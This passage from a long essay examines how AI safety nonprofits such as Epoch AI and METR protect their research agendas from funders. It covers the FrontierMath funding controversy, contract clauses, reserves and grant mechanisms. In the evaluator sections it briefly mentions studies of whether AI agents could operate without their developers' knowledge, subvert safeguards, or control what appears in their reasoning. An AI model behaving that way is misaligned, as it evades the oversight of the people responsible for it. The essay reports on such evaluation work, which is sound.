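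If the foundation had refused to wait, the stricter rule would have required the director to decline, possibly wrongly. The original offer would take 0.6 researcher-years from project 2 and add 2.0 to project 5. That is a good trade unless a year on project 2 is worth more than about 3.3 times a year on project 5. However, the director would be guessing that ratio with $500,000 on offer, and the calculation leaves out two colleagues who may get stuck without their lead. She could ask for an exception, approved in writing by a board member who does not raise money. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Basken that universities can use basic rules to forbid egregious behaviour by donors, but that administrators will still have to make yes-or-no decisions, and the same is probably true of nonprofits.

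### Loopholes

If an agenda is broad enough, the rule excludes nothing. Almost any testing project would match an entry that says "evaluate advanced AI". A director can check for this by giving a colleague ten recent calls for proposals and asking which ones the agenda rules out. If it rules out only one or two, the entries need to be narrower. In *What is Epoch?* (2025), Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, admits that the organisation changes focus fairly often and that outsiders find its priorities hard to understand. Changing focus may be sensible for a group that follows a fast-moving field, but it means outsiders cannot check a new project against a stable list.

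A group can also add a project after a call for proposals appears. A director could read a funder's list of topics in February, put one of them on the agenda in March and apply in April. The project would then be on the agenda before the offer, as the rule requires, but it would have been put there for the money. To prevent this, the rule should say that a project added after a funder made its interest known can't justify a grant from that funder until the next scheduled review of the agenda. Private conversations are harder to deal with, since a director may learn what a funder wants months before it publishes anything. It helps to note beside each project who suggested it and when.

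A proposal's title may fit the agenda even when the study's purpose does not. Basken describes documents from the University of Kansas, where a lecturer funded by the Koch family pitched a study of local population shifts. The study would look routine to the public, but he promised that its real aim would be to "promote smaller government". A department that had population research on its agenda could have approved the study from its title. The director needs to compare the agenda with everything the researchers have promised the funder, including in emails.

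Projects can change after passing the test, too. Coefficient Giving kept its 2025 call open for three months after the deadline so that applicants it had asked to revise their ideas could resubmit. Applicants to the Challenge Fund typically spent two weeks reworking their proposals with a sponsor from the AI Security Institute. These revisions may well improve a project, but the director should check the final version against the agenda before signing.

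The hardest loophole to close is that funders can choose which projects on the agenda to fund. Suppose the nonprofit in the example wins a new grant each year that pays for two more people to work on the benchmark, and the foundation renews the earlier grants. After three years, nine people work on the top three projects and six on the benchmark, which the nonprofit ranked fifth. Every grant met the stricter rule, and no higher-ranked project lost anyone, but 40% of the researchers now work on the benchmark, and they will help to write the next agenda. Open Philanthropy starred its favourite topics in its 2025 call, so this could easily happen to a group whose agenda includes both starred and unstarred work.

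This kind of growth may still be good, since the extra benchmark work might not get done otherwise. A nonprofit that wants to limit it can cap the share of staff who work on lower-ranked projects. The right cap depends on how much better the top projects are and how much the organisation worries about its character changing.

### The yearly check

Once a year, the director can compare planned and actual staff time to find displacement that nobody noticed when the grant arrived. For each project ranked above a funded one, she subtracts the researcher-years it received from those it was due, counts any negative result as zero, and adds up the rest:

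Shortfall = Σ max(0, planned − actual)

In the example, the revised offer left 4.0, 2.9 and 2.0 researcher-years for the top three projects. Suppose they actually received 3.8, 2.2 and 2.0, while the benchmark took 3.0 instead of 2.1. The shortfall is 0.2 + 0.7 + 0 = 0.9 researcher-years, about 10% of the time those three projects were due. A project that receives more time than it was due adds zero to the shortfall, because extra time on one project does not make up for neglecting another.

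The calculation uses researcher-years because percentages can mislead when an organisation grows. Hiring two people for the benchmark would reduce the top three projects' share of staff time even if those projects kept all the time they had. But the director should look at percentages as well, because the calculation gave a shortfall of zero for the nonprofit with six people on its fifth project.

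A shortfall is only a reason to ask questions, because Project 2 may have hit a technical dead end, in which case moving people off it was sensible. The director should also ask about projects that have disappeared from the agenda, because a project dropped to keep a funder happy will not show up as a shortfall. Staff usually have a rough idea of how they spent each month, which is accurate enough to spot a gap of 0.7 researcher-years but not one of 0.1. Nobody seems to have tested whether a check like this changes what nonprofits do.

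### Objections to the rule

Small organisations may not survive a policy of taking grants only for planned work. Suppose a group of four has enough money for four months, and its only offer is a year's funding for three of them to do work that is not on its agenda. Under the policy, it turns the money down and closes. If it accepts, the fourth person can continue the top project and the group has a year to find other funders. Accepting would be reasonable if the group has a realistic chance of finding them, but the director should treat the grant as an exception with an end date and decide in advance not to renew it on the same terms. If the group has no realistic chance, the grant only postpones the closure, and the staff might do more good by joining other organisations now. Muehlhauser said in 2011 that it would make sense for his organisation to fold and transfer its staff and donors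 if others did its work better.

*AI safety orgs should apply for government grants* makes a broader case for taking money from unfamiliar funders. It argues that philanthropy cannot pay for all the work the field could do, and that governments will soon have money for AI safety but won't know what to fund. It warns that if weak proposals arrive first, officials will get used to them, and better research will look strange later. On this view, a grant is worth having partly for what the funder learns from it, a benefit that a ranking of research projects leaves out.

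The post acknowledges that groups might end up doing work unrelated to safety. It says that the lead researcher should keep the project on course and that the people coordinating the applications will screen out bad ones. They may be capable of this, but they also want the applications to succeed. An agenda dated before the call would let someone else check their judgement. A group with such an agenda could still apply by proposing work from it, and could still show officials what good research looks like.

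Another objection is that nobody can list next year's opportunities in advance. No nonprofit could have planned to investigate the attack on Hugging Face before it happened. But a nonprofit can include work in its agenda that depends on an event, such as investigating serious AI incidents when a company will share its records. It can also leave some money uncommitted. The Singularity Institute told GiveWell (2011) that it wanted a slight surplus for "opportunities that might come up", such as conferences and people it might want to hire. Such money also helps test a new idea, because a group that will spend its own reserves on something probably values it. Groups without reserves can't do this, and they are the ones that most need an answer to the objection.

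The most serious objection to the rule is that it protects a bad agenda from outside judgement. Researchers can become attached to a problem, and an outsider may see its weaknesses first, as Open Philanthropy arguably did with MIRI's research in 2016. A funder who will use the results may also know better what is needed. The AI Security Institute says the research it funds could feed into its tests of real models and its advice on policy, so when it asks for a particular method, it may be responding to a gap that outsiders cannot see. Epoch's director says partnerships help the organisation identify "more urgent and relevant" projects.

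The MIRI board member mentioned earlier, however, argued that funders' intuitions are usually less detailed than those of people working on a problem. She thought that in a field without agreed methods, researchers who constantly try to satisfy evaluators will avoid the unusual approaches that might matter most. This is a good argument for giving researchers some security, but it doesn't show that any particular group's intuitions are right. The organiser of AI Safety Camp similarly argued that a refusal is not strong evidence that a project is bad. She had not been impressed by the competence of the field's funders, though she was also defending a programme that needed money.

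An organisation can listen to a funder's arguments without taking the funder's money. One donor who shared some of Open Philanthropy's doubts about MIRI gave to MIRI anyway, saying he would rather tell it his concerns than try to change its direction by withholding money. But criticism is easier to ignore when no funding depends on it, so a nonprofit that adopts the agenda-only rule should regularly ask outsiders to review its agenda, including some who don't expect to fund it or compete with it for grants. Without such reviews, a group following the rule could continue a failing line of research for as long as its existing donors were willing to pay for it.

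### When an offer should reopen the agenda

An offer for work that is not on the agenda is worth a review if it brings information that could change the ranking of projects. The funder might know that another group has nearly finished the organisation's second project, or that a government will soon make a decision on which nobody has good evidence. The offer might also include access to an unreleased model, making a previously impossible project possible. A large sum shows how much the funder wants the work, but it is weak evidence that the work is important. Requests from several funders for the same work are better evidence if each reached the idea separately, but they may all have taken it from the same adviser.

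It helps to decide in advance what would change the agenda. In 2011 Muehlhauser said his organisation would shift its efforts considerably if new discoveries suggested that advanced AI was far off but catastrophic biological terrorism was only a decade or two away. It might also concentrate for a while on building a wider movement if charities like Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate to effective causes, kept doubling every year and sending skilled people into work on existential risks. Neither of these triggers was a grant. When an offer arrives, the director can check whether anything on such a list has happened, which is easier than judging a new argument for changing the agenda when agreeing with it would bring in money.

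During the review, the director needs to find out whether the funder has persuaded her or she is rationalising. She can start by asking whether she would still pursue the project if the funder turned her down, but people are poor judges of what they would do, so her behaviour is better evidence. If she thinks the topic is important, she should be willing to spend some unrestricted money on it before the grant is certain, and to send the funder to another group that could do the work better. If she finds the topic urgent only when her own organisation will be paid for it, she has probably not been persuaded. She could also ask two researchers to rank the new project among the existing ones without telling them about the funding offer, although in a small office they may already know.

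The organisation's past decisions can also help. Suppose it has changed its agenda eight times in five years, each time towards a topic that a funder had just offered to pay for. If good arguments favoured funded topics only half the time, this would happen by chance once in 256 times (0.5⁸). But funders may often be right. If good arguments favoured funded topics 80% of the time, eight in a row would happen about 17% of the time (0.8⁸), which is hardly suspicious. A director who trusts her funders' judgement will therefore learn little from this record, and should look more closely at whether she ever spent unrestricted money on the new topics.

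## Doing commissioned research without losing the agenda

A commission can change a project even if it was already on the nonprofit's research agenda. The nonprofit owes the client the promised work, even if its researchers no longer believe in the project. How much freedom they keep depends on the terms of the contract, so a director has to protect the agenda before she signs.

### The FrontierMath contract

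The best-documented commission in the field is FrontierMath, several hundred original mathematics problems that Epoch AI built to test AI models. A typical problem would take a specialist hours, and the hardest would take days. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that Nat Friedman, a technology investor, paid for a pilot. Epoch then approached several potential funders, and OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, which it owns.

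Epoch announced the benchmark in November 2024 without naming OpenAI. The best models at the time could solve about 2% of the problems. On 20 December OpenAI announced its o3 model with a score of about 25%, and Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support. Epoch did not yet disclose that OpenAI owned the problems and could see most of the solutions.

The people who wrote the problems knew little more than the public about OpenAI's involvement. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, more than 60 mathematicians had signed agreements to keep the problems confidential, and most reportedly believed that only Epoch would use them. Epoch had told some of them that an AI company was paying, but had not named it. In January 2025 a contractor complained in an online post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, and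 Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised in the comments.

Epoch gave two accounts of its silence. Besiroglu wrote that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing who the funder was and what data the funder could see. Epoch later said that it had needed OpenAI's permission to go public, which it requested before the November announcement and received only shortly before the o3 announcement. But it also said it had always been free to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work. Both accounts can be true if the contract covered only OpenAI's name and the details of its access. In that case, the contract doesn't explain why so many mathematicians weren't told that an AI company was involved.

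Epoch planned to hold back the solutions to 50 FrontierMath problems so it could test OpenAI's models on ones whose answers the company had never seen. It was still finalising this set in January, so it could not yet confirm o3's score. OpenAI had promised not to train models on the rest, but only verbally. One commenter told Epoch to get the promise in writing, and a contributor replied that even a written promise would be hard to check. OpenAI staff said they had not used FrontierMath to guide o3's development.

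The secrecy harmed trust in both organisations. *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (Meyer, 2025) quotes the AI critic Gary Marcus, who thought OpenAI had presented o3 so as to look closer to human-level AI than it was. Another commenter on the contractor's post did not mind Epoch taking OpenAI's money, but said people would stop trusting Epoch because it had concealed the funding.

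There is much less evidence that the money changed Epoch's agenda. Friedman's pilot came first, and Epoch was already looking for someone to fund the larger version. A commenter who put the cost at between $400,000 and $2 million suspected that Epoch would not have built the benchmark without OpenAI. Even if that is true, it would only show that the money expanded Epoch's work. Showing that it distorted the agenda would require knowing what Epoch's staff would otherwise have done and how Epoch had ranked that work.

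Later commissions are harder to judge, because one contract can easily lead a group towards whatever the client wants next. OpenAI went on to pay for more difficult problems and, in 2026, for an audit of the data and a verifier for a related set of open problems. However, Schmidt Sciences and Coefficient Giving have also paid for FrontierMath work, so OpenAI is not the only funder that values it.

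The contract may have changed what the benchmark was useful for. If only Epoch can run it, the public gets a score for each finished model. A developer with its own copy can also test dozens of small experimental models to see which changes help, which may help it build powerful AI sooner. Several commenters thought this betrayed contributors who had hoped to create a warning system. Another thought the value of informing the world probably outweighed the speed-up. Either way, a director should treat a benchmark that only her organization can run and one that a developer can also run as different projects, and rank a commission on her agenda only after she has seen the terms.

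Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to publish the same information without being asked. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* now states near the top of the page that OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it.

### Seven clauses

Seven clauses in a research contract have the most effect on who controls the work. The safe versions below are starting points for a lawyer, and the notice periods are only suggestions.

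| Clause | A safe form | The failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The contract lists the questions, the models and the staff time. Any addition needs a written amendment with its own price and deadline. | Small requests gradually take staff from higher-ranked projects. |
| Acceptance | The client has 15 working days to reject the work, and only for missing criteria set out in the contract. | The client withholds payment until the conclusions improve. |
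| Ownership | The nonprofit owns the results and licenses them to the client. If the client must own them, the nonprofit keeps a permanent right to use and publish them. | The nonprofit cannot build on its own research. |
| Publication | The nonprofit may publish without approval. The client sees a draft two weeks earlier and may point out errors and confidential details. | The client vetoes a report or reviews it forever. |
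| Confidentiality | Only listed kinds of information are secret, for a fixed period, and the nonprofit may tell readers that it left something out. | The client calls an embarrassing result a trade secret. |
| Disclosure of the payer | From the day of signing, the nonprofit may tell anyone who is paying and what the client can see. | Contributors and readers find out too late. |
| Termination | Either side may leave with 60 days' notice. The client pays for finished work and committed staff, and the nonprofit may publish its findings so far. | The client cancels the project to bury a bad result. |

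The contract's scope affects the agenda most directly. Suppose an AI company pays the nonprofit in the earlier example $500,000 for two researcher-years on its benchmark, and the contract also entitles the company to "reasonable further tests". If these tests add a quarter to the work, they take another half a researcher-year, worth $125,000, which the nonprofit must fund from general support or take from the projects at the top of its list. The nonprofit also needs the right to propose substitute tests. Otherwise, researchers who discover that a test measures the wrong thing will have to finish it anyway.

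Clients have difficulty deciding whether to accept work that nobody can check quickly. In June 2026 Epoch corrected 135 FrontierMath problems and removed another 12, together 42% of the set. A client who finds mistakes like these can reasonably expect the nonprofit to fix them. A good acceptance clause sets a date after which the client pays for corrections, so old commissions do not keep interrupting new research.

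Epoch got part of what it needed on ownership. OpenAI owned the problems, but Epoch could test any company's models on them and publish the scores. Epoch could not share the problems with anyone else without OpenAI's written permission, which makes it hard for other researchers to check the benchmark.

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI agents, has negotiated publication terms with several companies, although none of them pays it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating without their developers' knowledge. Some earlier agreements had required METR to submit its reports for approval. This time the companies had no right to approve the public report, though they received a draft a week before METR planned to publish it. They could still redact their own non-public information,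 and until they had approved what METR could disclose, any of them could leave the project without the public finding out. This undermines METR's right to publish, because a company that expects a bad report can withdraw, and readers will see only the companies that stayed.

METR later got better terms from Anthropic. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic gave up the right to block METR's assessments. Anthropic can ask METR to remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of a model's architecture. METR may tell readers what kind of information it removed and whether it thought the removal was justified.

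OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research, another evaluator, has a different restriction. According to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI's staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may tell readers that it refused. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. These terms protect Apollo's conclusions fairly well, though readers may have to accept some of them without seeing the evidence.

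Confidentiality also causes problems inside the nonprofit. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy, from public information to information that METR keeps from some of its own staff. Rules like these help a nonprofit win companies' trust, but colleagues who cannot see a project's results cannot judge whether it deserves its place on the agenda. The contract should therefore let the director and at least one senior researcher outside the project see everything.

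### How METR and Epoch AI choose their payers

METR relies mainly on donations and has not accepted funding from AI companies. It also refuses donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction, which rules out gifts through an employee's donor-advised fund. METR was previously open to donations from these employees as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half its funding.

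METR has one paying client, the European AI Office, which oversees advanced AI models for the EU. METR helps it develop methods for assessing the risk that people lose control of AI, and the contract provides a small part of METR's income. METR also makes significant use of free access to companies' models, for its general research as well as its evaluations.

Free access may give a company more influence than a modest payment would. METR could replace a donor, but only OpenAI can let it examine an unreleased OpenAI model. METR is unusually open about this influence. It wrote in its Frontier Risk Report that it relied on good working relationships with companies, and that this influenced the silent exit option and how hard it resisted redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. These choices show that a nonprofit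 can have reasons to please a company even if it refuses the company's money. However, METR stands by its conclusions, and the choices concerned how it reported on a topic it had already picked.

Epoch AI gets most of its funding from grants and donations, but also sells research. Its published client list includes OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, along with investment firms, the UK government and the European AI Office. The list also includes METR, for a software engineering benchmark. Epoch prefers partners whose decisions will affect the course of AI, especially governments. It also prefers work it can publish, but makes exceptions for sensitive government advice. It promises to disclose research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry. Epoch also invests some of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares, which gives it a financial interest in the industry apart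 from its clients.

Epoch's list names its clients, apart from some engagements worth less than $30,000. It does not show what each client pays, so outsiders cannot tell how much Epoch depends on any of them. Publishing each client's approximate share of annual income would fix this without revealing exact prices.

METR's policy is better for a group that judges whether companies are behaving safely, because readers do not have to wonder whether a fee softened the verdict. It would be costly for Epoch, which spends much of its time on data and benchmarks that companies also want. But Epoch's policy has an advantage for protecting a research agenda, because it includes checking the topic of each project, which a ban on company money does not. METR argues in *Why donate?* that independent funding has been crucial to pursuing the most promising research. This is plausible, but the page asks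 for donations.

### What clients offer a nonprofit

Commissioned work can make a nonprofit less dependent on foundations, which would help Epoch. Coefficient Giving gave about $48 million, or 96%, of the roughly $50 million in donations for which Epoch lists an amount. If Coefficient stopped funding it, paying clients could keep part of the organisation going while it looked for other donors.

However, client income pays for a nonprofit's own research only if the price is higher than the full cost. If a nonprofit charges a margin *m* above full cost and has no other income, the share of research time it can spend on its own projects is

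*m* / (1 + *m*)

With a margin of 20% over cost, five researcher-years of client work cost $1.25 million and bring in $1.5 million. The $250,000 surplus pays for one researcher-year on a project the nonprofit chooses, so clients get five-sixths of its research time. Even with a margin of 40%, they get more than 70%. Epoch's policy of charging at least as much as industry consultants is therefore sensible, but selling unrelated work is a poor way to finance a research agenda. Commissioned work is much more worthwhile when the client's project is already on the agenda, because the nonprofit then wants both the work and the surplus.

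Clients also put researchers in contact with people who use the research. Epoch says its partnership with EPRI, an electricity research institute, made its work on AI's energy demand more accurate. This is plausible, because people who plan power grids know things that AI researchers don't. A client's willingness to pay is also better evidence of interest than a polite comment on a free report. But it shows only that the research is useful to the client, and an AI company may pay well for work that does little for anyone else.

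Access to unreleased models is a weaker reason to take payment. For its Frontier Risk Report, METR examined the most capable internal models at four companies, including their unedited reasoning, and it takes no compensation for such work. A less established group might find it harder to get access without a contract, but a director who wants access should still ask for it on its own before offering to sell anything.

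The case for a commission is strongest when a project is high on the agenda and costs more than foundations will pay. FrontierMath may have been such a project. Epoch needed money to pay dozens of mathematicians to write problems, and free access to OpenAI's models would not have provided it. If Epoch had refused company money on principle, it might have had to build something much smaller. It could have taken the commission and still insisted on telling the mathematicians who was paying. Besiroglu himself said Epoch should have made this a non-negotiable part of the agreement.

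### Who will pay the outside evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring independent evaluators inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the idea. Later that month President Trump presented a voluntary accord that encouraged AI companies to work with an external auditor or evaluator. Nobody had settled who would pay, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators needed "a viable business model" (also published by Formosa Deportiva as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026).

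Anthropic will directly fund one evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, while it discusses pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators objected to such arrangements in an open letter, arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. They have a good point, because a firm in Accenture's position could lose far more than its evaluation fee by publishing a harsh report.

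When a nonprofit uses its own money, its donors pay to inspect some of the richest companies in the world. Anthropic gave six METR researchers access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. At the $250,000 per researcher-year used in the earlier examples, they would cost $1.5 million a year, and METR probably pays more because it competes with AI companies for staff. METR can afford this, since its *Updates* records about $71 million in new commitments over six months in 2026. Experienced researchers are harder to replace than money, and the six could be nearly a quarter of METR's technical staff, since its website lists at least 25.

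Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs predicted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that a team of six would spend most of its capacity keeping up with Anthropic's internal documents. He based this on security audits and had no data on METR. But if he is right, the team will have little time for its own research, and METR will face pressure to send more people.

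METR recognised this risk years ago. In *Clarifying METR’s Auditing Role*, it made any expansion into auditing depend partly on hiring enough people "without detracting from our top priority of developing the science" of evaluation. Its publications since then give a rough idea of how its work has changed. In 2025 it published six evaluations of AI models in partnership with their developers, and two reviews of companies' reports or methods. In 2026, up to early November, it published two partnered model evaluations and at least eight broader reviews, investigations and tests of companies' safeguards.

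This change began before the calls for evaluators in September 2026. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) had already announced regular assessments of whole companies instead of single models. There is little sign that assessments have crowded out METR's other research. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, includes a new benchmark built with Epoch, a study of how well AI models can control what appears in their written reasoning, and a survey of AI's effect on technical workers' productivity. However, these lists of publications give little information about staff time, and most of the work predates the embedded team. A better test will be whether METR keeps producing research like this in 2027.

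Companies can also influence evaluators' agendas by choosing what to let them examine. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to assess four claims, including that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' safeguards. OpenAI intends the first assessments to complement its safety cases, which are its arguments that a model is safe enough to train or use. Checking these arguments is valuable, but an evaluator who thinks the main danger lies elsewhere will have to study it in the time left. The blogger thezvi welcomed the agreements but thought they fell short of Altman's promise of employee-level access.

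Anthropic's three-tier system could have a similar effect on smaller groups. At the lowest tier, groups such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. If Anthropic decides who moves up, even an unpaid group that wants better access has a reason to pick questions Anthropic will find useful and avoid ones it will resent.

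A levy would make an evaluator's income depend less on a company's goodwill. Each company would pay into a common fund, an outside body would choose the evaluators, and no company could take back its share after a bad report. The outside body would then have a good deal of power over what evaluators study, but it could reserve part of the fund for research they propose themselves.

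## Arranging funding so that researchers set the agenda

A levy would help only the groups that evaluate AI companies, but any nonprofit can gain more control over its agenda by changing whom it asks for money, how much it saves and what it charges. Funders can do even more, because they set the terms of the grants.

### What unrestricted money pays for

Rethink Priorities studies animal welfare, global health and AI. Donors tie most of its money to particular projects or causes, and its main institutional funders typically give it no unrestricted money. It says it used unrestricted gifts to start several of its most influential projects, including a study of how to weigh the welfare of different animal species and early research on whether AI systems could be conscious. One such gift let its philosophers work on the questions they thought most important, not just those foundations had commissioned.

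These claims come from fundraising appeals, which naturally mention the successes. The organisation's global health team is a more measurable example. In 2025 it completed 12 commissioned projects, for clients including the Gates Foundation, and spent only 5–10% of its time on research it chose itself. It wants to reach 20%, which would cost about $207,000 a year out of a budget of $1.035 million. To pay for this from commissions alone, it would have to charge clients 25% more than full cost. It is asking donors instead, and Open Philanthropy has agreed to match unrestricted gifts to the team up to a total of $400,000.

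Unrestricted money can also keep research going after its funder leaves, but Rethink Priorities had too little of it to do so. In 2024 Good Ventures, whose withdrawal from some AI work caused the dispute described earlier, also stopped funding work on wild animals and farmed invertebrates such as shrimp and insects. Open Philanthropy had paid for most of Rethink Priorities' recent work in both areas. Rethink Priorities appealed for $920,000 to sustain its nine-person animal welfare team. Another foundation, the Navigation Fund, agreed to support the insect research through 2026.

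For 2026, Rethink Priorities expected to spend about $915,000 on invertebrates, all from gifts restricted to that purpose. It planned to spend none of its unrestricted money on this work, partly because it had little and needed reserves. It also cited the preferences of several important unrestricted donors. Those donors were influencing how the organisation spent their gifts even though the gifts carried no restrictions, so general support may not leave every decision to the researchers.

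### Individual donors

Individual donors sometimes fund ideas that foundations consider too undeveloped, as MIRI's early donors did, but they can also influence an agenda. Rethink Priorities tells supporters that gifts of $1,000 to $10,000 from a handful of people can shape which programmes go ahead. One supporter asked about research on comparing welfare between species, which the organisation had not scheduled. It replied that dedicated money would make the work more likely and that about $2,000 would pay for working out what a project might involve. He offered the $2,000. Planning this small does little harm, but a director should still ask whether the work was already on the agenda.

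Finding enough individual donors also takes work. About 350 people gave to MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, and they contributed an average of about $5,000 each, not counting the matching grant. A nonprofit with a $2.5 million budget would need nearly 500 such donors every year, and most nonprofits are much less well known than MIRI.

### Reserves and several funders

A reserve gives a nonprofit time to look for a funder who likes its agenda, so it does not have to take the first offer. Let R be the reserve, B the annual budget and s the share of the budget that a departing funder used to pay. If spending and other income stay the same, the reserve lasts for

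T = 12 × R / (s × B) months

A nonprofit with an annual budget of $2.5 million and a reserve of $1.25 million would have 10 months to replace a funder who gave 60% of its budget, because the reserve would have to cover $1.5 million a year. It would have 30 months to replace a funder who gave 20%, or $500,000 a year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund takes six to eight months to complete a grant round, so 10 months might allow one application there, while 30 months would allow several.

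| What happens | Time to replace the money |
|---|---|
| A 60% funder leaves at once | 10 months |
| A 60% funder pays half its usual grant for one more year | 16 months |
| A 60% funder gives a year's notice and pays in full until it leaves | 22 months |
| A 20% funder leaves at once | 30 months |
| Three 20% funders leave together | 10 months |

Having several funders protects a nonprofit only if they decide separately. Three foundations that follow the same adviser could all withdraw in the same month, so a nonprofit that relies on them is no safer than one with a single funder, and it has to write three sets of applications and reports.

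Reserves also have drawbacks. A reserve of $1.25 million could instead fund five researcher-years at $250,000 each. Some donors may see a large bank balance as a reason to give elsewhere. An adviser to an earlier Survival and Flourishing Fund round warned that groups that save their grants tend to receive less later, which pushes them to expand even when they would do better to stay small.

Restricted money is a poor reserve because a nonprofit may not be able to move it to the work that needs it. In September 2025, Rethink Priorities held $4.94 million for its different areas of work, enough for about 10 months at that year's rate of spending. The global health team had nearly 15 months of funding, but the philosophers had only six and a half. In the formula, R should include only money the director could spend on the work at risk.

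### Charging full cost for restricted work

When a nonprofit sets a price to cover its full costs, it should include any part of the work that matters to it but not to the client. Rethink Priorities' survey team almost never publishes its private commissions, and even when a client would allow it, nobody pays for the extra work of writing a public report. If the team included that work in its quotes, some clients might pay for it, and the team could decide whether projects for clients who wouldn't were still worth doing.

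Higher prices will drive away clients with little money, including small charities whose questions may be important. Rethink Priorities plans to raise $100,000 for a fund that would subsidise research for such groups. A fund is better than an informal discount because donors decide to pay for the subsidy and the organisation can see how much it costs.

### Longer grants and earlier notice

Funders can remove much of the pressure on a research agenda by giving general support for several years. HHMI's five-year appointments do something similar for individual scientists. But a longer grant mostly postpones the pressure to please the funder until renewal approaches. A funder can reduce that pressure by deciding about renewal a year before the grant ends, so that a nonprofit it turns down has time to find other money.

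In the example, a full year's notice costs the funder $1.5 million that it would rather spend elsewhere. Paying half for a year costs $750,000 and gives the nonprofit six extra months. A multi-year promise also makes it harder for the funder to respond if AI develops in an unexpected way or the nonprofit loses its best people. The grant agreement could let the funder stop paying after fraud or the departure of named leaders, but not because the nonprofit chose a different research question.

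### What happened after MacKenzie Scott's gifts

The best evidence on large unrestricted gifts comes from the donations of MacKenzie Scott, who gave away $19.2 billion in five years. More than 2,450 nonprofits received money, and the median gift was $5 million, according to MarketBeat's *MacKenzie Scott's Nearly $20 Billion in Donations Has Had a 'Transformative Effect'*. Many recipients didn't expect the gifts, so they had little chance to change their plans to win them.

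Other funders worried that small groups could not handle so much money and would face a "financial cliff" when it ran out (Beasley, 2023). The Center for Effective Philanthropy, which advises donors, studied the recipients for three years. In the first year it surveyed more than 700 of them, and 277 replied. Nearly 90% of those who replied had never had a larger unrestricted gift, and 73% were hiring staff or consultants (Fortune, 2022). The second survey went to 1,545 nonprofits, and the 632 that answered reported few problems (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2023). The researchers also interviewed the leaders of 40 groups.

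The final report, the Center for Effective Philanthropy's *Breaking the Mold* (2025), drew on 813 recipients and 243 foundation leaders, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. The Center also compared recipients' tax records with those of similar organisations that Scott had not funded, and found that the gifts had made recipients financially stronger. The feared funding cliff had not appeared, though Fortune (2025) added "at least not yet", and the report warned that the full effects could take decades to understand.

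The tax comparison is the strongest part of the study, because it doesn't depend on what recipients chose to report. But Scott may have picked organisations that were already likely to do well, and comparing them with the tax records of similar groups can't fully correct for this. The surveys are weaker, because well under half of the recipients replied in each of the first two years, and those who did had reason to speak well of a donor who might give again. The Chronicle of Philanthropy also noted that the center had received $10 million from Scott in 2021, although it left itself out of the survey.

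The findings suggest that nonprofits can manage large gifts, but they show little about research agendas. In the first year, 98% of those who replied said they were using the money to improve existing programmes and start new ones. A group could give that answer whether it had finally started its top project or had expanded in every area at once. To tell these cases apart, the center would have needed each group's ranked list of projects from before the gift.

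### Open calls and regranting

A funder can also invite proposals without listing topics. ACX Grants, a programme connected to the blog Astral Codex Ten, considers ideas from many fields. It received 654 applications in 2025 and funded 42, according to *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025). It turned down some good ideas because its evaluators could not examine them closely enough to feel comfortable funding them. So even when applicants can propose what they like, unusual work may be rejected because it is harder to judge. If each unsuccessful application took only a day, applicants also spent a total of 612 days on them.

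Another option is regranting, in which a funder gives several people their own budgets and lets each decide what to support. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* records $5.1 million in 331 grants by 22 regrantors. In the cycle that began in spring 2025, regrantors made 146 grants totaling $2.0 million, an average of about $14,000.

Regranting can help groups that larger funders avoid. Four regrantors gave Lightcone a total of $135,000, and two of them said it had trouble getting money from the usual sources. One person's support can also be enough. Joel Becker gave Lyptus Research, a new AI safety group in Sydney, all of the $150,000 it had raised on the site.

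But the sums are small. All the grants in the cycle together would not have covered a year's costs for the nonprofit with a $2.5 million budget. Regrantors tend to know the field and its people, which helps them judge proposals but gives their acquaintances an advantage. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, asked the research group Forethought to apply and then gave it $200,000. Four other regrantors added $165,000, so the largest grants may reflect a shared opinion more than 22 independent opinions.

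### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund combines opinions

The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses a more elaborate method, called the S-Process, to draw on several people's judgement. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes the main stages, and participants in earlier rounds have explained how the software allocates the money.

1. Jaan Tallinn chooses the evaluators, called recommenders. In 2025 there were six on the Main Track and three on each of two tracks about freedom and fairness, and they could support applicants from any track.
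2. The recommenders declare conflicts of interest and read the applications.
3. For each applicant, a recommender draws a curve of how much good each extra dollar would do. The curve may fall or stay level, but it may not rise.
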